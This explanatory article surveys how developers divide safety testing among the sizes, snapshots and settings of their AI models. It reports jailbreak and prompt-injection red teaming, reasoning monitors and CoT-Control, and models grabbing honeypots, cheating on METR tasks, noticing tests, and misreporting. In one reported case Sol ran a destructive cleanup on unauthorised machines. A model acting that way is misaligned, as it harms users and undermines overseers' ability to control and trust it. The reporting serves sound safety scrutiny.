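# How safety testing is divided among the versions of an AI model

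## What versions does a model come in, and what counts as testing one?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, computer code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Before a release, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test whether the model would help someone make a weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether people can bypass the filters around it. They report the results in a system card, which some developers call a model card.

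Developers usually release models in families, with a flagship, which is the most capable member, and one or more siblings that are smaller, faster and cheaper. The original developer or someone else may then modify an existing model to make a derivative. A variant is any version that users can run, including the same weights under different settings. Because testing takes time and money, a developer who has tested one variant thoroughly will often treat the result as evidence about another. Whether that is sound depends a good deal on how the second variant was made.

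### How variants come about

The simplest kind of version is the size tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the flagship; Terra, a lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka interprets these as three model sizes with different training budgets, though he calls this mapping loose.

Developers also make small models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. They can do this with other companies' models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on text written by its own reasoning model, R1. People outside a company cannot always tell a distilled sibling from a separately trained one. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna "use the same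 types of data and training" as the flagship, Astra, which doesn't establish whether they were distilled from it. An outsider can also distill a model without its weights, by collecting enough of its answers. Anthropic tries to hinder this by having Claude Fable 5 pass certain distillation requests to a less capable model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

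Compressed copies are made from a finished model's weights. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Google released 4-bit copies of its Gemma 3 models in April 2025 so the models would fit on ordinary graphics cards. Volunteers quantize most popular open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and share the results online. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the network. In 2024, Nvidia pruned Meta's Llama 3.1 from 8 billion weights to about 4 billion, then used distillation to recover some of the lost ability.

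Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data without changing its size. The American company Nous Research, again an outsider, made its Hermes 4 models in 2025 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1. Developers also fine-tune their own models, sometimes only for testing. OpenAI trains "helpful-only" versions to answer instead of refusing, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Two of the biology scores OpenAI reports for Astra come from such a version.

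A model can also come in snapshots, which are successive sets of weights under one product name. OpenAI put out new releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, a month after the first. Its index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists two October 2026 updates that concern GPT-6 Luna, which came out on September 22. The same model name can therefore refer to different weights in different documents, and OpenAI warns in its cards that its scores for older models may come from versions later than those it launched. Weights can also change just before a release. For o3-mini, a small reasoning model of January 2025, OpenAI (2025) had outside red teams test a near-final checkpoint, then made small further changes to the training and judged that the risk recommendations remained valid for the version it shipped. It ran most of its other tests on the final weights.

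The last group shares identical weights and differs only in how the developer serves them:

- **Reasoning effort** sets how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Developers who use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's programming interface can choose among six levels, from "none" to "max", according to notes in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*.
- **Parallel computation** spends more computing power on one question by running several lines of reasoning side by side. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with this setting switched on. For GPT-5.6, "pro" is likewise a mode and not a separate model.
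- **Looser safeguards** open up subjects that the ordinary product blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the pair as "two configurations" of one model, with the extra restrictions on Fable.
- **A different harness**, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can turn a chatbot into an agent that works for days. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents of this kind, built on GPT-6 Astra.

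Safeguards can also change which model answers a user. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for most applications a query flagged by the cybersecurity filter goes to Opus 4.8, and one flagged by the biology filter goes to Opus 5. A tester who asks Fable 5.2 biology questions may therefore be testing Opus 5 instead.

These choices multiply. Take a family with three sizes and six reasoning settings, and suppose that each size also exists at three numerical precisions, say 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight:

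3 sizes × 6 reasoning settings × 3 precisions = 54 configurations

The 54 versions use only nine distinct sets of weights, because changing the reasoning effort doesn't change the weights. A pro mode that users can switch on or off at any effort level would double the total to 108. Raschka counted 72 versions of GPT-5.6 by leaving out precision and multiplying the settings in OpenAI's own products (two work modes, three models, six effort levels and two speeds). Fine-tuning can produce any number of versions, because every new set of training data makes a new model.

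### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI has used one set of hacking challenges, ExploitGym, for both. The capability evaluation measures how often a model builds a working attack, which GPT-5.6 Sol did on at most 30.3% of the challenges. For the propensity evaluation, OpenAI added a honeypot, or bait outside the assigned problem, to difficult ExploitGym problems. Sol went for the bait in 59.6% of cases and solved the assigned problem honestly in 0.3%, while GPT-6 Astra never touched the bait.

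Astra is better at hacking than Sol. On Sandbox Bench, another of OpenAI's tests, it succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while Sol succeeded against one. Capability therefore rose from Sol to Astra while this unwanted behavior fell to zero, so neither score would have been a good guide to the other. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

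Some tests mix the two kinds. In one, OpenAI asks a model to finish a task without overwriting a user's files. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the files alone, but 0.44 when it also had to get the task right. A model can look careful simply by achieving little, which matters when testing a small model.

A safeguard test examines the protections around the model (filters, monitors and account checks). OpenAI's engineers, for example, searched for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past refusals on many subjects without fresh work for each. They then measured how well an attacker could use the best one they found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks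 in the first campaign and on none after OpenAI added further protections. The model remained able to do the tasks and only the protections changed, so a safeguard result doesn't apply to a variant that runs without the same safeguards.

Developers also choose settings according to the kind of test. For the August release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. It ran capability evaluations at maximum effort to get an upper bound for the settings on offer. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound on what a model might do, since better prompting, more training or a different harness could reveal greater capability.

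### Fixed benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a set of questions given unchanged to every model. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model or its safeguards fail, changing tactics based on the responses. OpenAI uses both methods to test resistance to jailbreaks.

Its fixed set consists of prompts written by attacker programs that were told to jailbreak past GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI notes that low scores are expected for the older models because the prompts were written to jailbreak them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which is a sensible way to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. Even so, a fixed set favours a variant that the attacks were not written to beat, so anyone comparing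 two variants on one should check which of them the attacks targeted.

The adaptive test uses attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation of several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful for a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*, which is a much stricter standard than an average. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of getting unsafe help, the model passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the model has a 99% chance of passing with one attempt, but only about a 37% chance with a hundred. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could well be lower.

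Results also depend on who does the testing. Four private firms red-teamed GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and it expected further work to find more. A report that red teamers found nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly they searched.

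### How much testing is that?

Developers can measure the effort in several ways, and OpenAI has published figures of each kind, scattered over different cards.

| Measure | A published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | OpenAI, GPT-5: more than 5,000 hours of red teaming | Skill, and how much of the system testers could see |
| Outside testers | OpenAI, GPT-5: more than 400 people | Time per person, about 12 hours on average |
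| Computing time | OpenAI, GPT-5.6: over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search | How efficient the attacking program was |
| Number of evaluations or attempts | OpenAI, dots: 2,638 attempts with malicious emails in one test | How varied the attempts were |
| Weeks of access | OpenAI, GPT-5.6: over a month for four private firms | How many people used the access |

Microsoft's red team tested gpt-5-thinking for OpenAI and reported the effort as more than 70 experts, several weeks, and close to a million adversarial conversations across 18 areas of harm. On its Fable 5.2 page, Anthropic writes that it tests its models extensively, but it gives no figures there for the amount of testing and refers readers to the system card for the results.

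These units can't be converted into one another, and even figures in the same unit can mislead when compared across releases. OpenAI measures computing time in hours on the equivalent of an A100, an older Nvidia chip. It reports 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, or about 80 years on one chip, and 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't show whether Astra had more or less red teaming than GPT-5.6, because the Astra figure covers only one measured portion of the work and excludes the computing used by the attacking programs. OpenAI also says its newer attackers accomplish more in each hour.

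Repeating a 700,000-hour search for each of the 54 configurations above would take 37.8 million hours. No developer is likely to do that, and much of the work would be redundant, so developers will have to rely on some results from one configuration when assessing another.

### Tests reported and tests run

System cards are the main public evidence of which variants a developer has tested, and they include only what the developer chose to publish. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected to this because Pro was probably the best system in the world for several dangerous kinds of work. They conceded that OpenAI may have tested Pro internally, although they would bet that it ran nothing as thorough as the published suite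 for Thinking. After readers pointed them to earlier cases, they added that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra computation around it. Their evidence shows that the public had no safety results for Pro, which is a legitimate complaint, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released Pro without testing it, as their title claims.

A developer can have good reasons to leave a test out of a model's card. The safeguards section for GPT-6 Sol and Luna is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI withheld details that might help attackers. Cards also change after release. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card in August 2025 and added a section on the model's written reasoning in April 2026. One of the two test suites in that section dates from 2026, so the original card probably omitted the test because nobody had run it, though readers in 2025 couldn't have known that.

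An explicit statement is much more useful. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI writes that it did not rerun its safety evaluations for the pro setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where the model was close to a danger threshold and extra computation might have pushed it over. Stating this reasoning lets readers dispute it. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had asked for roughly this kind of statement when o3-pro, an earlier model of the same type, came out without its own card. A commenter on Mahajan's post quotes him as writing that if OpenAI had skipped the full assessment because the results would have been much the same, "they should just say that".

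## How does OpenAI divide its tests within a family?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 covers the flagship, Sol, and the smaller Terra and Luna, and many of its tables have a column for each model. OpenAI reports results for all three on most tests that use a fixed set of prompts and an automatic grader. Newer methods, long investigations and evaluations by outside organizations cover Sol and occasionally Terra.

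| Test in the GPT-5.6 card | Sol (flagship) | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, in text and images | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Prompt injection (known attacks) | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Overwriting of a user's files | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Simulated mental-health conversations | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Refusal of dangerous biology and hacking requests | Reported | Reported | Reported |
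| Hacking challenges for the High level | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Control over written reasoning | Reported | Reported | Not run |
| Deployment simulation, disallowed content | Reported | Not run | Not run |
| Deployment simulation, misaligned behavior | Reported | None reported | None reported |
| Monitorability of written reasoning | Reported | None reported | None reported |
| Biology tests for the Critical level | Reported | None reported | None reported |
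| Hacking test for the Critical level | Reported | Inferred from Sol | Inferred from Sol |
| Outside capability evaluations (SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, METR) | Reported | None reported | None reported |
| Outside alignment evaluations (UK AISI, Apollo Research) | Reported | None reported | None reported |

"Not run" means OpenAI says it limited the test to the other models. "None reported" means the card has no result, though OpenAI may have run the test internally.

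### Tests with results for all three models

Most of the tests in the upper part of the table are easy to repeat. Once OpenAI has built one, running it on another model probably takes little more than computing time. For disallowed content, OpenAI uses prompts that resemble difficult real conversations, removes the filters that normally surround a model, and checks whether the answers break its policies. The prompt-injection test hides hostile instructions in material the model receives from its tools. In the mental-health test, a program plays the user over a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI warns against reading the scores as everyday error rates, because it chose many of the prompts for their difficulty.

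The hacking challenges are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a program or decode a file to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI picked 63 that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. All three new models passed the threshold for High, the second-highest level on OpenAI's risk scale, below Critical.

OpenAI rated all three models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It says this is the first time smaller and faster members of a family have received a High rating. That depends on whether GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous model for everyday ChatGPT conversations, counts as such a member, because OpenAI had already treated it as High in the same two areas. For Terra and Luna, the rating means that OpenAI now has to show that each model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

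In the third category, AI self-improvement, OpenAI placed all three models below High, but it published less evidence on Luna. Its written findings on tasks such as debugging research code and speeding up the training of a small language model discuss Sol and Terra but do not mention Luna.

### Forecasts of behavior in real use

OpenAI uses deployment simulation to try to predict how a model will behave with real users. It takes GPT-5.5's past ChatGPT conversations with users who allow the company to use their data, removes the last reply, and has Sol write a new one. A program then labels the new replies. From these labels, OpenAI estimated, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also ran it on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it could measure, and found that the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2.

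The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. The benchmark of difficult prompts can't produce such an estimate because it doesn't sample ordinary use. OpenAI says it evaluated only Sol for this card because it is still expanding the technique. That is a fair reason for a new method, but it leaves Terra and Luna without a forecast.

OpenAI also simulated Sol's work as a coding agent inside the company. It resumed recorded sessions partway through with either GPT-5.5 or Sol, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded the agent's conduct for severity from 0 to 4. Sol rarely reached level 3, which means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. In one real session, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual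 machines. Sol couldn't find them and ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

OpenAI suspects the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. It matters whether the smaller models share this trait, because people use them for the same kind of work. Luna, for example, runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The closest published evidence on Luna is the file-overwriting test, on which it did worst of the three models. That test doesn't cover the other things OpenAI saw Sol do, such as copying login credentials between machines or reporting a calculation it hadn't done.

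Terra and Luna have no published results from the simulations, and such results would also be useful because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Sol's written reasoning very rarely mentioned how it would be graded or monitored in the simulations. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming, and found much more of it in some purpose-built tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks. OpenAI takes the low rate in the simulations as support for the method.

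### Tests of written reasoning

Some of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading what a model writes to itself before it answers. To measure how well this works, OpenAI gives a monitor Sol's reasoning, its actions, or both, and asks the monitor to detect a particular behavior. An example is an empty promise to keep working after the conversation ends. The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases correctly cleared)

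A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases. On average, Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Some individual comparisons use very little data, with only two to five true cases for each of Sol's results on the empty-promise test.

A related test, CoT-Control, measures whether a model can change its reasoning on request. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might also hide its intentions from a monitor. Sol followed the instruction in 1.3% of cases when its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra scored close to earlier models. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving Luna out.

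### Ruling out the Critical level

OpenAI reports its tests for the Critical level only for Sol. In biology it used three tasks that stand in for the ability to design new pathogens:

| Task | Sol's score | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how well variants of a virus shell will package DNA | 0.529 (rank correlation) | 0.600 |
| Pick the one protein in five that binds to a target | 7.6% | 30% |
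| Design DNA that binds a given protein better than a free tool does | 13.7% | 90% |

The cybersecurity test, VulnLMP, gives a model the source code of widely used and well-defended software, including browsers, and lets it pursue many lines of attack over several days. OpenAI found that Sol could turn some crashes into partial control of a program but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI applies this result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller than Sol and do worse on easier hacking tests.

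OpenAI also concludes that none of the three models is Critical in biology, but it gives no comparable argument for the siblings. This probably matters little for two of the tasks, where Sol scored far below the thresholds. Sol came closer to the threshold on the virus-shell task, so a score for Terra would have been useful there. Using the flagship's results to clear its siblings also works only if the flagship passes. OpenAI later announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability after testing a newer model, and a result like that can't be used to rule it out for a model's siblings.

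### Outside evaluations

Five outside organizations contributed seven evaluations to the GPT-5.6 card, and all seven are of Sol. As OpenAI summarizes them:

- **SecureBio**, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version, presumably one trained not to refuse. It concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.
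- **Irregular**, an AI security company, gave Sol 197 challenges in attacking current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, and some of the solutions used serious flaws that nobody had known about.
- **The UK AI Security Institute** (UK AISI) ran three evaluations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Sol finished all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute also checked whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research, finding no confirmed cases when it did nothing to prompt them, and whether monitors could catch Sol misbehaving.
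- **METR**, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, detected so much cheating that it did not consider its main measurement of Sol robust. It relied on other evidence to judge that Sol would not fully automate AI research.
- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, found no sign that Sol was substantially more dangerous than earlier models. Sol wrote that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol may simply be less open about noticing.

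The METR result is a good example of the scrutiny that Terra and Luna miss. An automatic benchmark produces a score whether or not the model cheated, and people had to look at the individual attempts to decide that METR's number was unreliable. The card includes no outside evaluation of Terra or Luna, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Access is part of the reason, at least for the UK institute, which tested Sol before release because OpenAI gave it early access to that model.

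Even for Sol, some results come from versions other than the one that went on sale. SecureBio tested earlier checkpoints and a modified version, so applying its results to the model that was sold requires assuming that the final training changed little.

### Which model did the red teams attack?

OpenAI gives two main figures for its red teaming of GPT-5.6, 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search and a month or more of testing by four private firms, but does not break down either by model. At the start of its section on safeguards, OpenAI writes that descriptions there apply to all three models unless it names specific ones, which taken literally includes the red teaming. However, it describes the automated work as an attack on "our model", in the singular, and the one attack for which it gives success rates was against Sol. Sol probably received most of the effort, but the card does not give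 enough information to work out how much went to the other two.

The private testers got access on June 3, about five weeks before the general release. They looked for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI let them see things a real attacker could not, including the monitoring model's reasoning and live classifier labels. UK AISI had similar access and also saw the exact wording of the policies. A limited preview of all three models began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several weeks of pressure-testing, but it does so while introducing Sol's safeguards.

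On August 3, 25 days after the general release, OpenAI added another kind of red teaming to the card. It used GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trained by self-play so that the model keeps discovering new strategies. GPT-Red attempted prompt injection, in some cases by playing a user who tries to override the system's instructions and in others by planting instructions in the output of an outside tool. OpenAI describes this as a test of "the GPT-5.6 models", which is the card's clearest reference to automated red teaming of models other than Sol.

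Some of the work on Sol will also have helped Terra and Luna, because the three models share some of their protections. If a tester finds a phrase that gets past a shared monitor, OpenAI can fix the monitor for the whole family. Fixing a protection that only one model has doesn't help the others.

### Luna's lighter safeguards

All three models have a two-step monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the content is dangerous, and the system blocks it if it is.

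For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read patterns in the model's internal signals while it writes. These classifiers help the first step identify the topic. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system also pauses sending the answer to the user until a separate check determines whether to block it. Luna doesn't have these classifiers. It has an updated version of the topic classifier from earlier releases, followed by the same reasoning model.

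OpenAI says it fits the safeguards to each model's capabilities. This is sensible in principle, since Luna is the weakest of the three at hacking and jailbreaking it would give an attacker less. The effort of training and tuning activation classifiers separately for each model may also have played a part, though OpenAI doesn't mention this as a reason for leaving them off Luna.

However, the card doesn't report separate results for Luna's safeguards, even though the first step of the monitoring system works differently on Luna. For the family as a whole, OpenAI reports that the system flagged 94.8% of high-risk examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on a deliberately difficult set. The card also gives no Luna figure for the jailbreak whose success rate OpenAI reduced from 10.0% to zero. If the activation classifiers caused part of that improvement, the same attack might still work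 on Luna. OpenAI's internal safeguards report is more detailed than the public card and may well settle the question, but outsiders have only the general statement that each model's safeguards are sufficient.

Users can also switch models when a filter blocks them. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and some of the people they block are doing legitimate work. ChatGPT and Codex therefore make it easy to retry a prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI doesn't name these models. If Luna is one of them, some of the requests that Sol's filters block will go to the family member with the fewest reported tests.

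### Earlier releases

The GPT-5.6 card gives more information about sibling models than some of OpenAI's earlier documents gave about other versions. For o3-mini and GPT-5's pro setting, both in 2025, OpenAI at least told readers that it was relying on one version's results for another.

By November 2025, OpenAI was publishing shorter supplements. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safety measures. The addendum covers both models. This was important because a third option, GPT-5.1 Auto, chose between them for each question, so a ChatGPT user could get answers from either one without selecting it.

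Test results were also missing for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces the Thinking model as the first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability, so Pro's results were missing at a time when extra computing power had become more of a concern.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant, its everyday chat model, a separate card. The card includes tests of the model's cyber capabilities, some of them on a cyber range (a simulated network to attack), and sections on self-improvement and safeguards. A fast chat model would have needed less coverage if OpenAI had simply assumed it was less dangerous than the flagship.

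The GPT-5.6 card includes results for GPT-5.5 Pro as a comparison on two of the three biology tests for the Critical level. On the DNA design task, Pro succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5 and 13.7% for the newer flagship, Sol. On the protein task, which allows four attempts, Pro scored 0% and ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. All of these scores are far below the thresholds. They show that OpenAI ran at least some dangerous-capability tests on a pro version, and that a pro version can score higher than a later flagship. Neither table has a result for GPT-5.6's own pro mode.

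### New weights in August

OpenAI replaced the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Luna in ChatGPT with new versions four weeks after the July card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement dated August 6, covers the new versions. The July versions of Sol and Luna stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, and Terra did not change, so five sets of weights were in use under three names.

OpenAI tested both new versions, Sol and Luna, for disallowed content, mental health, jailbreaks, health advice and factual errors, and it reassessed their dangerous capabilities. It gave them the same ratings and safeguards as the July models. It also added tests of how they treat users under 18 and reported results for both. The prompt-injection table includes only Sol, although OpenAI writes that both versions perform on par with earlier models.

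The supplement has no section on alignment. In the July card, that section contained the simulations of misaligned behavior and the tests of written reasoning, so the only public results from those are from July. Sol had been the best-tested member of the family, but most people who used it in ChatGPT after August 6 were using weights without a published alignment evaluation. A smaller change in training might not affect the results much, as OpenAI argued for o3-mini, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument about alignment in the supplement.

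In the repeated tests, the new Sol did worse than the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which the new models were replacing, in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies was 0.901 for Sol and 0.967 for GPT-5.5 Instant, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI saw no such worsening in experiments with real users and said it would investigate the disagreement. Because OpenAI compared the new Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant rather than with the July version of Sol, readers can't tell from the result how much Sol itself had changed. The August tests also used low reasoning settings, which would complicate a comparison with the July version.

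### The GPT-6 family

In the GPT-6 generation, the flagship is Astra, and Sol, the name of the GPT-5.6 flagship, now belongs to a smaller sibling. OpenAI's overview of Astra's safety compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, including on difficult requests that came from human red teaming. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and revised its alignment section six days later to explain which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to the training. These details matter because Astra's results may later stand in for its siblings', and a model can do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

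OpenAI released the middle model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, more than seven weeks after Astra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate alignment section for Terra, with the honeypot test and tests of whether Terra respects warnings and automatic review of its actions, and whether it avoids deceiving users. The addendum also has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and users under 18. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the only result under the alignment heading was the test of control over written reasoning, so OpenAI now publishes considerably more about how its middle model tends to behave.

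This matters in practice because Terra is a capable model. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* that it matches Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. OpenAI is promoting Terra for high-volume tasks such as reading invoices and entering them into accounting software. One benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equal in general, or how they compare in hacking or biology. But if customers can get the same office work done for a tenth of the price, many of them will choose Terra, and its mistakes could affect more people than Astra's.

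Luna has changed more quickly. OpenAI lists two October updates that concern it: a joint update with GPT-6 Sol, and an addendum for Luna alone, dated October 29, less than six weeks after Luna's release. The same list includes separate entries for specialist models such as GPT-6 Cyber. With updates this frequent, OpenAI must repeatedly decide which of a model's earlier results it can keep, as well as how to divide tests among the members of a family.

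## Do other developers divide their tests the same way?

Anthropic, Google and xAI all publish cards for smaller models, and like OpenAI, they run the slow and expensive tests on only a few models. They test the rest in different ways. Anthropic gave its smallest 2025 model a shorter set of automated tests, while xAI repeated most of the benchmarks from its flagship's card. Google sometimes runs a full assessment and sometimes compares a new model with one it has already assessed.

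| Smaller model | Dangerous-capability tests reported | Outside testing reported | Taken from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Automated tests in biology, autonomy and hacking | Prompt injection only | Nothing |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | Automated tests in biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion | None | Verdicts on autonomous hacking and on radiological and nuclear risk |
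| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Extra hacking tests | None | Overall verdict, from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Full assessment, including expert red teaming | None in the card | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | A comparison with 3.7 Flash, without scores | None | Overall verdict, from Gemini 3.7 Flash |

All five models have their own cards.

### Anthropic's long and short cards

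In 2025 Anthropic's models came in three sizes, from smallest to largest: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September and Haiku 4.5 in October. The Sonnet card is about 148 pages long. The Haiku card is 39 pages, partly because Anthropic refers readers to the Sonnet card for its methods, threat models and thresholds.

Anthropic tested Haiku for everyday misuse in much the same way as Sonnet. It measured how often each model handled plainly harmful requests safely (99.38% for Haiku and 99.29% for Sonnet) and ran automated conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams. It also tested Haiku for political bias by asking for arguments on both sides of an issue and comparing the answers. With extended reasoning switched off, Haiku's answers were noticeably lopsided 5.3% of the time, the same as Sonnet's. Across both settings, the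 rates were 10% for Haiku and 3.3% for Sonnet. Anthropic notes that Haiku got worse when it reasoned for longer, unlike most earlier models, so Sonnet's results would have predicted Haiku's poorly.

The tests for catastrophic risk were lighter. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 under level 3. For Haiku, it ran what it calls rule-out evaluations, to confirm that the model was far enough from having dangerous abilities to be released under level 2. It used only automated tests, with no expert red teaming and no uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help.

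Anthropic compared Haiku with Sonnet 4, an older model that it had already released under level 2. Haiku scored lower on a virology test (0.32 against 0.36) and on three of four parts of a benchmark of laboratory skills. It did better than Sonnet 4 on the first of two longer virology tasks (0.76 against 0.60) and on part of a test of getting dangerous DNA orders past a supplier's screening. On the second longer task it did worse (0.17 against 0.58), and Anthropic took this as a sign that Haiku isn't reliably good at designing genetic sequences. Anthropic judged the results as a whole sufficient for a rule-out.

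That seems a reasonable reading, and Anthropic was cautious in other ways. It tested several snapshots, including some trained without refusals, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests. It also ran its level 4 biology tests, on which Haiku did clearly worse than Sonnet 4. But Anthropic had decided not to use expert red teaming, which could have helped explain the conflicting scores. More also depended on Haiku's tests than on Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic used Haiku's shorter set of tests to justify weaker protections, while it applied the stricter ones to Sonnet 4.5 as a precaution because it couldn't rule out level 3 risks.

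In the autonomy tests, Haiku solved 36.6% of a set of hard software problems, below the 50% threshold. Sonnet 4.5's card includes results from the same benchmark, two more suites of AI research tasks, and a survey of Anthropic's staff. For hacking, Anthropic ran a subset of its tests on Haiku, which solved 15 of 32 challenges, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5's card has a whole chapter on hacking, with challenges from the security company Irregular and attacks on simulated networks.

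The difference is larger still in alignment and outside testing. UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 but not Haiku. Sonnet's card has about 25 pages on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Haiku's has none. Anthropic reported three tests of whether Sonnet could secretly sabotage a task but chose only one for Haiku. Outsiders did test Haiku's resistance to prompt injection. SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte had helped design some of the biology tests, but Anthropic ran those itself.

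Anthropic says government testers weren't involved because Haiku 4.5 "is not considered a frontier model". Similarly, it skipped a full assessment of the model's welfare because Haiku didn't advance the frontier of capabilities, so it expected no substantial new concerns. This is a sensible reason to skip a search for abilities that no earlier model had, but a weaker reason to skip tests of behavior, since a model can behave unusually without being unusually capable, as the political-bias result shows.

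Haiku's card also has a different kind of omission, the full results from Anthropic's scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail and worse. Haiku behaved almost perfectly in them, but it often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the good scores enough to include the full results.

Sonnet 4.5 didn't get the full set of tests either. Under Anthropic's rules it wasn't "notably more capable" than its predecessors, so it didn't need a comprehensive assessment, and its tests for catastrophic risk were mostly automated too. It was the middle size, but on many tests it outscored Opus 4.1, the larger model then on sale. Anthropic gave it the long card, which suggests that expected capability counted for more than size.

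### Fable and Mythos

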